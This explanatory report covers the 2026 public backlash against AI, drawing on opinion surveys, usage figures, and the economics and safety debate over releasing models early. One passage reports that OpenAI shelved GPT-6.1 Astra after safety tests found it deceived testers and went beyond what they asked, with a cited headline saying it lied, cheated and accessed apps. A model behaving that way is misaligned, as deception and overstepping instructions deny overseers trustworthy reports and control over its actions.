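# The public backlash against rapid AI adoption, and the tension between tool quality and speed of release

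## Language-model tools, how fast they spread, and what people object to

On May 8, 2026, the real estate executive Gloria Caulfield gave the commencement speech to arts, humanities and communication graduates at the University of Central Florida. They booed when she told them that the rise of artificial intelligence (AI) was the next industrial revolution. Caulfield turned around to ask what had happened, conceded that she had struck a chord, and asked if she could finish. 404 Media's *Students Boo Commencement Speaker After She Calls AI the 'Next Industrial Revolution'* reports that somebody in the crowd yelled "AI SUCKS!" The crowd cheered when she next said that AI had not been a factor in people's lives only a few years before. *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026* (Hollingsworth and Gecker, 2026) reports that the jeering started again when she said that AI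 was now in the palm of their hand.

Clips of the speech spread quickly, and reporters treated it as one sign of a wider backlash against AI. Backlash here means organized or widespread opposition, expressed through surveys, refusal to use the tools, protests, votes, lawsuits or union bargaining. Much of that opposition concerns rollout, when a company gives a tool to its customers or staff. Since late 2022 companies have put AI tools into search engines, operating systems, call centers and offices, often before anyone knew how well the tools worked there. Some of their reasons for moving early are good, but customers and workers have to deal with the errors.

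### How a language model can be fluent and wrong at once

Most of these tools run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text, computer code or answers in reply to a request. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, usually called chatbots, are the two such products that most Americans use. "Generative AI" is a broader term that also covers programs that make images and video.

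Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word in a passage. The model assigns a probability to every word that might follow (strictly, to fragments of words), and the training software then slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, developers train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of merely continuing it. To write the reply, the model calculates probabilities for the next word, picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

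Language models get a lot of practice with grammar, tone and layout because these recur in nearly every passage of their training text. The year of a minor court ruling may appear in only a handful of passages, or in none. The model still produces a plausible next word, and after "the court ruled in" that word is a year. The result can be a fluent sentence with the wrong year. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false statement that a model presents as fact.

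Newer products reduce these errors by searching the web, running the code they write, or working through intermediate steps before answering. Many also cite sources. An answer is grounded only if the sources it cites support its claims, and a link doesn't guarantee that they do.

It is also hard to predict where language models will make errors. A model may write a difficult program correctly and then misstate the opening hours on a web page. People are more predictable because they mostly learn easy skills on the way to hard ones, so someone who can explain a tax treaty can presumably copy a figure out of a table. A model's answer can also change when a question is reworded, or even when it is repeated, since most products choose among likely words partly at random. A good demonstration is therefore weaker evidence for a language model than it would be for a dishwasher. Even if a company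 tests a model on a thousand questions and finds, say, 95% of the answers correct, it might have little idea which of tomorrow's answers will be wrong, especially if customers ask things that the test left out.

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, conducted for Google and the research arm of the Ad Council, a nonprofit that makes public-service advertising. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% found its results very trustworthy. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check the output at least some of the time, though people probably overstate this sort of diligence. Still, some of the work of catching errors has moved from the company to the user.

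### How fast the tools spread

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. CTV News reported that it had 900 million weekly users by late February 2026, and that OpenAI announced later that year that it had passed 1 billion active users. On September 29, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's Gemini had 950 million users in July, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Companies and market analysts produce these counts using different methods, so they are better for showing scale than for ranking products.

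*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,119 U.S. adults whom the Pew Research Center surveyed in February. Fifty-one percent did not use chatbots, 25% used them several times a week or less, and 24% used them daily (Pew Research Center, *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, 2026). The share of users was about a third in 2024, according to Pew's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). The real growth may be somewhat larger than these figures suggest, because Pew changed its question in between. The older version asked whether people had *ever used* a chatbot, which would count anyone who tried one once and gave up.

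Six in ten Americans read AI summaries at the top of search results, more than use a chatbot. The summaries appear when people search, so people don't have to seek them out as they would a chatbot.

As of August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page of running survey results. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, and between 8% and 17% in seven other industries. Speakers tend to cite the yearly or daily figure depending on the point they are making. Survey results also depend on the wording of the question. In February, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reported that 50% of employees used AI in their role, while Pew found in the same month that only 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. Gallup's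 question covers any AI, however rarely someone uses it.

Some workers have started using AI before their employers adopted it. In March 2025, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues asked 3,362 public-sector workers in ten countries whether they used generative AI themselves and whether their organization had adopted AI (*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, 2026).

| Region | Workers who had used generative AI | Workers who said their organization had adopted AI |
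|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 84% | just over 50% |
| United States | 70% | 32% |
| European Union (seven countries) | 65% | 19% |
| United Kingdom | 55% | 36% |

More than half of the respondents said they had too little guidance on using the tools. The levels in this table are surely too high for public workers as a whole, because Esnaashari and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies, and 41% of the EU group was under 30. The choice of sample is less likely to explain the gap between the columns, since the same people answered both questions.

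Gallup's larger US samples show a smaller gap between employees' use of AI and their organizations' adoption of it, and the gap is narrowing. In February, 50% of employees used AI and 41% said their organization had integrated it; by August the figures were 53% and 49%. So staff in many American workplaces tried the tools before management had a policy, but weekly use, at 32%, now trails official adoption. Only 26% of employees said in August that their organization had communicated a clear plan for AI.

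### What people object to

Students booed other commencement speakers that season, too. On May 9 graduates of Middle Tennessee State University booed Scott Borchetta, who runs the record company Big Machine, when he said that AI was rewriting music production. "Deal with it," he told them. On May 15 graduates of the University of Arizona repeatedly booed Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, according to Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026). Marquette University, in Milwaukee, kept Chris Duffey, an AI "evangelist" at the software company Adobe, as its speaker despite a student petition, and students booed him as well. At Harvard the comedian Ronny Chieng told students that their generation's mission was to "destroy AI", and *Ronny Chieng says what everyone's thinking about AI at Harvard* (General, 2026) reported loud applause.

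Booing is weak evidence of what a generation thinks. Nobody counted who joined in, and some of the booing at Arizona was about a separate controversy over Schmidt. The reasons students gave reporters are more useful because they differ. "AI backlash" covers at least four complaints: poor quality, forced use, fear for jobs, and distrust of the companies.

At a Glendale Community College graduation near Phoenix, an AI system read out the wrong names as graduates crossed the stage and left some names out. The college's president, Tiffany Hernandez, explained that the reader was a new AI system, and the audience booed. The college blamed technical issues and apologized. This particular complaint would not have arisen if the system had read the names correctly.

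In October 2026, students at Oakland University in Michigan criticized a plan to have AI read the names at an upcoming graduation, according to *AI reading of graduate names at Oakland University commencement draws pushback* (Shaykhet, 2026). Some of them may have feared a repeat of Glendale. But people also object to being made to use tools that work well, because someone else made the decision. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, makes this argument about Britain in *Down with AI doom* (2026), which openly sides with the resisters. She writes that her institute's research found public resistance to the rapid "imposition" of chatbots and similar tools, and that people resent having no say in a technology that others use on them. American students have a similar grievance. Sami Wargo, a Marquette graduate, said that most of her classes had banned AI, but job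 descriptions now ask her to "collaborate with AI", which nobody has explained to her.

Wargo had applied for about 30 jobs without landing one. Fear for jobs came up in nearly every interview. Madison Fuentes, who graduated from Central Florida in creative writing, told News 6 in *What made UCF graduates boo a commencement speaker talking AI?* (2026) that students accept that AI exists but find it hard that it takes job opportunities from them. Economists call such losses displacement, which includes jobs that employers never advertise as well as layoffs. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 was at its highest in a dozen years that spring, which fits the students' account but doesn't show how much of the rise is due to AI.

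Distrust of the companies has more to do with the people behind them than with their tools. Olivia Malone, who heard Schmidt speak at Arizona, said the speech felt like "the longest Gemini ad ever". In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, only 5% of Americans felt that the people or organizations leading AI development represented their interests.

These complaints need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Better software would have prevented the problems at Glendale's ceremony, but a customer-service program that works well is a greater threat to the jobs of people who answer the phones. An off switch addresses forced use but doesn't help a graduate find work. Some objections fall outside these four. Maggie Simmons, a student at the University of Denver, cited harm to the environment and to Black and minority communities, where the data centers that run AI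 systems have had disproportionate effects.

MIT Technology Review, in the article that *Media Monitor* summarizes, argues that people are frustrated less with the technology than with companies' efforts to push it into every part of life. This is the magazine's interpretation, not a survey result. It would help explain why use and dislike can rise together, but so would fear for jobs. A worker may use a tool every day because everyone else does, while fearing that its widespread use threatens their job.

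Most of this evidence is American and may not apply elsewhere. The magazine also found that people in wealthier countries tend to be more pessimistic about AI than people in poorer ones. Worldwide, the share of people who expect AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Stanford University figures in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). In the survey of public-sector workers, South Africans were the heaviest users and the most optimistic.

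### The speed of development and the speed of rollout

When Pew asked Americans about the pace of AI, about two-thirds said it was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. "Advancing" could refer to the development of more capable models, most of which happens inside a few laboratories, or to the rollout of AI in banks, schools, search engines and email programs. Pollsters therefore can't distinguish respondents who are afraid of what a laboratory will build next year from those who are sick of the AI button in a word processor.

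Caulfield's speech also treated the two as one, moving from an industrial revolution to a device in the graduates' hands within a few sentences. Politicians do the same when they promise to slow AI down without saying which part. The difference matters for policy, because a limit on training stronger models would not remove AI summaries from search pages, and a rule that bank customers can always reach a person would not slow any laboratory's research. Even if all development stopped tomorrow, companies could spend years installing existing models.

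The two speeds affect each other. Sales from rollout help pay for development, and each new model gives companies a reason for another round of launches. But an argument about one speed doesn't settle the other. Executives at several leading AI laboratories told Axios that they consider AI as inevitable as the rise of the internet. In the same article, Avriel Epps, an assistant professor at the University of California, Riverside, agreed that the underlying technology is here to stay but denied that it must therefore become part of every aspect of life. Companies choose where and when to install a model, and they could often do so later.

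## Why companies release AI tools before they are reliable

A company that waits a year to install a language model will probably get a better one for less money. Many companies launch now anyway, mostly for ordinary commercial reasons.

### What a company gains by going early

People who get used to asking ChatGPT have less reason to use a search engine, so a search company that waits for a more accurate model may lose users in the meantime. The labs that build the models compete for users in the same way. In September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and then two more models, Sol and Luna, with another planned for October. Gangwar (2026) called this pace "breakneck speed" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

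Investors add to the pressure. In *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, concedes that it looks weird to buy "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", and attributes the spending to a belief in universal prosperity. OpenAI spends this money long before earning it back, and until then user growth is one of the few things it can show investors. By August, both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

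Investors don't always reward companies for releasing AI tools quickly, though. In February 2023, Google advertised Bard, its hurried response to ChatGPT, with a clip in which the chatbot made a factual error about a space telescope. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day, Reuters reported in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (2023).

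Falling prices make it easy to add AI to many products. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of using a model about as capable as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024. The best models cost far more. A person would need about fifty hours to read 750,000 words, so a company can easily afford to generate more answers than it can afford to have people check.

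Companies also want data that only real users supply. Customers ask questions that testers didn't think of, rephrase them when the answer is useless, and complain. A company can use this data to find and fix errors, and its rivals can't see it.

### OpenAI's case for releasing in steps

OpenAI uses this last reason as a safety argument. It calls the approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a system early and gradually to learn from its use and correct it.

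OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that releasing AI systems gradually helps make them safer. The company used to expect very capable AI to arrive in a single jump, which would justify treating current systems with more caution than they seem to need, as practice. It at first withheld GPT-2, a 2019 model, over worries about malicious use. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems and believes the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It also argues that gradual release gives society time to adapt and lets people have the benefits sooner. Altman wrote in April 2026 that the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced, but that it led OpenAI to iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out".

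The best argument for releasing AI tools early is that some failures appear only in use. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in every 10,000 questions. A company that tests it on 1,000 questions has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. If customers then ask it a million questions a day, about 100 will get dangerous answers. The company could catch this problem by testing more, but not one that arises only with questions its testers never write.

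In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that limited internal use of a new model had exposed failures its tests had missed, and that it had paused access and built new tests from those failures. This is decent evidence that companies learn things from use that they don't learn from tests. It is weaker evidence for a wide launch, because the users were inside the company, OpenAI was watching them, and it could cut off access. When a company releases a chatbot to all its customers at once, failures can reach the public before anyone at the company learns of them.

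Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company's position tips it toward releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). He also accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. The GPT-2 release gives him some support, because OpenAI released a small version in February 2019 and the full model that November, which looks a lot like iterative deployment. OpenAI does say that if a model's risks outweighed its benefits, it might test the model in secure settings or limit it to trusted users. So the disagreement is mostly about how much evidence of danger should stop a release, or how much evidence of safety a release should require.

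The argument also applies better to AI laboratories than to their customers. A bank that buys a chatbot can rewrite its instructions or switch it off, but it usually can't retrain the underlying model and may not have anyone reading the transcripts.

### Two companies that would both rather wait

Companies sometimes launch even when their own managers would prefer more time. For example, two companies might have the same unfinished chatbot, and each can ship it now or wait until it works well. The table gives made-up profits for one company, depending on its own choice and its rival's.

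| This company's choice | Profit if the rival waits | Profit if the rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6 | 1 |
| Ship early | 8 | 4 |
| Ship early and pay a charge of 4 | 4 | 0 |

Leaving aside the charge for now, if its rival waits, a company earns 8 by shipping and 6 by waiting. If its rival ships, it earns 4 by shipping and 1 by waiting. Shipping is better either way, so both companies ship and each earns 4, although each would have earned 6 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Managers could understand these payoffs and prefer that both companies wait, but still ship.

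If a company that shipped early had to pay 4, perhaps through a fine or liability for the harm its tool does, shipping alone would earn it 4, less than the 6 from waiting. Shipping alongside the rival would earn nothing, less than the 1 from waiting while the rival ships. Both companies would therefore wait and earn 6, and neither would pay the charge. Any charge above 3 has this effect. With a charge of 2.5, each company would want to wait if its rival waited and ship if its rival shipped, so the outcome would depend on what each expected of the other.

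The companies could also agree to wait, but each would then gain by breaking the agreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to see the real industry in much the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives and argues that a coordinated slowdown would give the laboratories more time without taking away their commercial advantage. He adds that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. OpenAI takes a more favorable view of commercial competition, arguing in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that it drives progress, gives people choice and prevents a concentration of power.

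The example counts only the companies' profits. If an early chatbot does its users more good than harm, the race brings them that benefit sooner, and a charge of 4 would be a mistake. The example also assumes that launching early is profitable, which it wasn't for Bard. A charge makes sense when early launches are profitable and the errors harm people outside the company.

### Good enough to replace someone

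A company can profit from a tool that isn't good, as long as it costs even slightly less than the workers it replaces. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo analyzed the consequences in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), three years before ChatGPT was released.

Acemoglu and Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. Moving a task to a machine changes the demand for workers in two opposite ways. People lose the task, which they call the displacement effect. But the company's costs also fall, so it can lower its prices and sell more, and customers have more to spend elsewhere. This creates work in the tasks people still do, which is the productivity effect. Its size depends on how much money the machine saves.

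If a support call costs $5.00 when a person takes it, a machine that handles it for $0.50 displaces the person and saves $4.50. A machine that handles it for $4.80 also displaces the person but saves only 20 cents. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the second kind of technology "so-so", and it is now usually known as so-so automation. It is good enough to replace workers but not to raise productivity much, so workers as a whole may be worse off with a mediocre machine than with an excellent one.

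Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that companies pick the cheaper method and that, within a task, a machine's work can replace a person's. An unreliable chatbot doesn't satisfy the second assumption, which probably makes matters worse. If the $4.80 chatbot takes up an extra 15 minutes of each customer's time, worth $3, the call's total cost is $7.80, but the company still saves 20 cents. Companies that hand customer service to a chatbot, as the payments firm Klarna did, have to worry about that lost time only if annoyed customers leave.

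Defenders of early adoption explain weak results differently. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a broadly useful technology, such as computing or AI, requires a lot of investment in work like retraining staff, redesigning procedures and cleaning up data. Official statistics count the hours and money spent on this work but mostly leave out what it produces, so measured productivity is too low at first. Later, when companies profit from the new procedures, the statistics count the extra output but not the hidden investment behind it, and measured productivity is too high. On a graph, the error dips and then rises in the shape of a J.

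"The Productivity J-Curve", by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, is mainly about mismeasurement, though people often use "J-curve" to mean that a new tool makes things worse before it makes them better. After adjusting for hidden investment related to computer hardware and software, they estimate that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. They infer the value of that investment from companies' stock market values, so the estimate depends on investors being about right. They also assume that the investment builds something valuable.

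So-so automation and the J-curve can look identical in the first few years, because a company with flat productivity could have a mediocre tool or could be building something that will pay off. It helps to ask whether the company is retraining people and redesigning work. In a Gallup survey, only 26% of US employees said they had heard a clear plan for AI from their organization, which suggests that many companies aren't doing this, or at least haven't told their staff.

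### When harm is hard to undo

Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models how quickly a society should adopt a powerful technology whose dangers it doesn't yet know. In the model, the new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to do serious damage, in which case some of the industries that have adopted it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. Waiting therefore lets society learn more about the risk before more industries adopt the technology, and leaves fewer of them stuck if it proves harmful.

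The best path is to adopt a new technology slowly at first and then faster. When the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies left to themselves adopt too fast because they don't bear all the damage. A single rule for every industry helps but generally isn't enough.

These results depend on how society learns about the technology's dangers. In the basic model, that knowledge comes with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. OpenAI assumes that people learn about the dangers by using it. If OpenAI is right, some early use is worth its risk. That would be a reason to start where mistakes are easy to reverse, but it wouldn't require launching everywhere at once.

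Delay also has drawbacks. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure only a few years later, and Amodei gives this as a reason he personally feels the urgency of AI progress. His argument concerns the speed of development, but there is also evidence about rollout. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced a language-model assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could ignore. It increased the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

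The company began installing this tool in 2020, when language models were far weaker than they are now. If it had waited for a reliable one, it would have lost years of that gain, and its customers would have waited longer for help. Starting early did less harm partly because a person could catch the model's errors before they reached customers.

### Companies that held back

Companies sometimes slow a release over safety concerns. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" cyberattack abilities, so it expanded its safety tests and paused some internal work, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The model came out in September as GPT-6 Astra.

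Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On September 28, however, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what testers asked of it without checking back. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

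So a lab in a race can decide not to release a model, which the two-company example does not account for. Perhaps OpenAI expected a deceptive model to hurt it more than a month's lead would help. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company but argues that a private business should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

Some people inside the industry want rules that would bind every laboratory. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Noahpinion, an economics blog, defines "pacing" as intentionally slowing the development of AI capabilities. The main dispute is whether to limit the use of AI to design better AI. Amodei took up the idea in September,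 weeks after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation with five parts: mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most capable models. One proposal is to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

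*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November plan was poorly received outside Anthropic, with some of the suspicion directed at the company's motives. Anthropic had made an earlier call to slow down just after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, and not long after a funding round that valued it at close to $1 trillion. Scientific American reported that skeptics saw that call as a business strategy. They may be partly right, though that would not make the proposal a bad one. A market leader could well gain from rules that bind its rivals, and in the two-company example both companies gain from a rule that makes them wait.

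These proposals cover the development of the most capable models and barely address everyday tools. Amodei's five-part proposal would not have required Glendale Community College to test its name reader before the ceremony.

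## What surveys show about public opinion

Americans who feel mainly worried about AI outnumber those who feel mainly excited by more than five to one, according to the Pew Research Center, which has asked the same question every year since 2021. Other pollsters ask different questions, and the share of people giving a negative answer ranges from 35% to 55%, so the wording and date of each poll matter.

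### Concern jumped in 2023

Pew surveyed 3,488 U.S. adults from June 22 to 28, 2026, and asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Fifty-two percent were more concerned, 37% felt both equally, and 9% were more excited. The table gives the share who were more concerned in each year.

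| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern happened between December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and August 2023. Concern has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, and with a margin of error of about two points, those changes could be chance. In 2021, Pew Research Center used a longer question that described AI as computer programs. Concern was almost the same a year later under the current wording, so the new wording probably didn't cause the rise.

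Overall concern has stayed steady, but age groups have moved in opposite directions. Since 2023, concern has risen from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fallen from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Young adults were the least worried group in 2021, but by 2026 only people over 65 were more worried.

Acceptance of AI fell in Switzerland over the same period. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares surveys of 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023, both weighted to match the population. Respondents rated how acceptable it would be for AI to make seven decisions: spotting fake news on a social network, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing job applicants to interview, ending a patient's therapy, and releasing a prisoner. Averaged over the seven,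 the share who answered "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.87% to 30.09%. The share who wanted only a human to decide rose from 18.04% to 25.52%, though about two-thirds still preferred some combination of human and AI.

Some of this change may come from people who already objected becoming more strongly opposed. The milder answer, "rather unacceptable", became slightly less common, so the total who objected rose by only five points, from 47% to 52%. The drop in acceptance was statistically significant in five of the seven scenarios according to the paper's text, but in four according to its opening figure. University graduates' views stayed fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical.

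The seven decisions have little to do with chatbots, and the explanation of AI that respondents read used examples such as Alexa and self-driving cars. People may have applied their impressions of ChatGPT, or of the news coverage, to quite different systems. Baumann and colleagues can't show that the boom caused the change, because they had no comparison group that wasn't exposed to it, but the timing matches Pew's findings.

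Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from a yearly survey with Bentley University, reports that 39% of Americans believe AI does more harm than good, up eight points from 2025 but almost the same as the 40% of 2023. The 2026 figure therefore looks like a sudden backlash only when compared with 2025. Young adults are an exception, because the share of them who see more harm is now well above its 2023 level. Among those aged 18 to 29, it was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

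### Why pollsters get different totals

Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,397 adults by phone from March 19 to 23 for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fifty-five percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. In a poll for The Economist from May 9 to 11, YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adult citizens about AI's long-term impact on society, and 51% were pessimistic. Three weeks later, YouGov asked how AI would affect people personally, and only 35% expected a negative effect.

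| Pollster (2026) | What people judged | Negative | Middle, unsure or no answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% | 38% | 9% |
| Gallup | Harm or good that AI does | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Harm or good in their own daily life | 55% | 11% | 34% |
| YouGov, early May | Long-term impact on society | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| YouGov, late May | Effect on them personally | 35% | 28% | 37% |

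Much of the variation between polls comes from whether they offer a middle answer. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% do. Quinnipiac offers only harm or good, so nearly everyone picks one. Its figure is 16 points higher than Gallup's for harm and 25 points higher for good. Perhaps people with mixed feelings lean slightly toward good when they have to choose. This inference is rough because Quinnipiac also asked about people's own lives and Gallup didn't.

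People usually answer more positively when asked about their own lives. In the late May poll, they split about evenly on whether AI would be good or bad for them, but 41% expected its effects on the economy to be mostly negative and only 17% mostly positive. YouGov has found the same pattern on many other topics, so the gap may have little to do with AI in particular.

Offering a "not sure" option also changes the totals. In early May, 71% said AI was moving too fast, 27% said the pace was right and 2% said it was too slow, with nobody undecided. Three weeks later, 65% said it was advancing too quickly, 22% said about right and 1% said too slowly, and the other 12% presumably didn't know. Excluding that 12%, the "too quickly" share was about 74%, so the drop from 71% to 65% probably doesn't mean that concern had eased.

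In Quinnipiac's survey, 51 percent said AI development was moving faster than they had expected, but someone could give that answer and still be pleased with the pace.

Pollsters also find their respondents in different ways. Pew and Gallup recruit panels by random sampling, and Quinnipiac calls random phone numbers. YouGov picks its samples from people who signed up to take surveys, then aims to make them representative. Online survey volunteers might well feel differently about technology, but this doesn't seem to affect answers about AI's pace much. Pew found in February that about two-thirds of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, close to both YouGov figures.

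Whether young people seem to have turned against AI depends on the survey question. YouGov found that adults under 30 were less likely than older people to say AI was moving too fast (64%, compared with 79% of those over 65) and more likely to be optimistic about its long-term impact (33%). But they were also more likely to worry about AI replacing jobs that they and their families depend on (60%, compared with 51% of all adults).

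### Jobs and trust in companies

The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs has risen in Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac polls. Pew found that 71% expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expect more. Gallup found that 79% expect fewer jobs over the next 10 years, up from 73% in 2025 and the highest in the survey's history. In Quinnipiac's polls, which don't specify a time period, the share rose from 56% to 70% in eleven months and reached 81% among the youngest adults, those born between 1997 and 2008.

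People are much less worried about their own jobs than about other people's. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. People may be too optimistic about themselves, or they may know their own work well and overestimate the danger to everyone else's.

News and rumor probably shape these expectations as much as experience does. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believe that they or someone they know has lost a job to AI, but adds that research finds such losses are far rarer than people think. One layoff can also lead to many of these answers, since a laid-off worker may have dozens of friends.

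Trust in companies' use of AI is low and fell in 2026, although it is still higher than in 2023 and 2024. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. In March, 76% of respondents told Quinnipiac that businesses weren't open enough about their use of AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) also found that 47% feel the people leading AI development don't represent their interests, up from 37% a year earlier. Most of that increase seems to come from people who previously said they didn't know enough to judge.

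Seventy-four percent of Americans think the government is doing too little to regulate AI. But according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, only 31% trust it to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The global average was 54%.

### Is the backlash a vocal minority?

Defenders of fast adoption often suspect that a small, loud group makes AI look less popular than it is. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026), a book about the creative industries, contrasts a vocal minority with a silent majority, relying partly on 2024 YouGov consumer polling. It also describes artists who denounce AI in public but use it privately for chores such as contracts and marketing copy.

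Much of the visible evidence of a backlash against AI comes from people who chose to speak up, so it may overstate public opposition. Britain's government received about 11,500 responses to its consultation on copyright and AI, and 88% of those who used its online form wanted AI companies to license copyrighted work in every case. That percentage can't be applied to the British public as a whole.

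But people who speak up online are sometimes less hostile to AI than the general public. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found that posts about generative AI were mostly positive, with illustrators a notable exception because companies had trained models on their art without consent. That summer, Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI.

Random samples are the right test of public opinion because the pollster chooses whom to ask. In Gallup's survey, 39% of people think AI does more harm than good, 52% see equal harm and good, and 9% see more good. Those who see more harm are a minority, but they outnumber those who see more good by about four to one. Worry about the pace of AI also crosses party lines. In early May, 77% of Democrats, 69% of independents and 68% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast.

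The best polling evidence for AI's defenders is that Americans accept many hopeful claims about it. YouGov showed people statements without naming the speakers. Sixty-five percent agreed with Google's Sundar Pichai that AI will open up ways of doing things that we can't yet imagine, and 54% agreed with Sam Altman that it will change jobs as earlier technologies did. Only 22% agreed that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligent AI, so most of the worried public doesn't expect a catastrophe. However, people tend to agree with statements pollsters show them, and 83% also agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI doesn't know what love, work or friendship mean.

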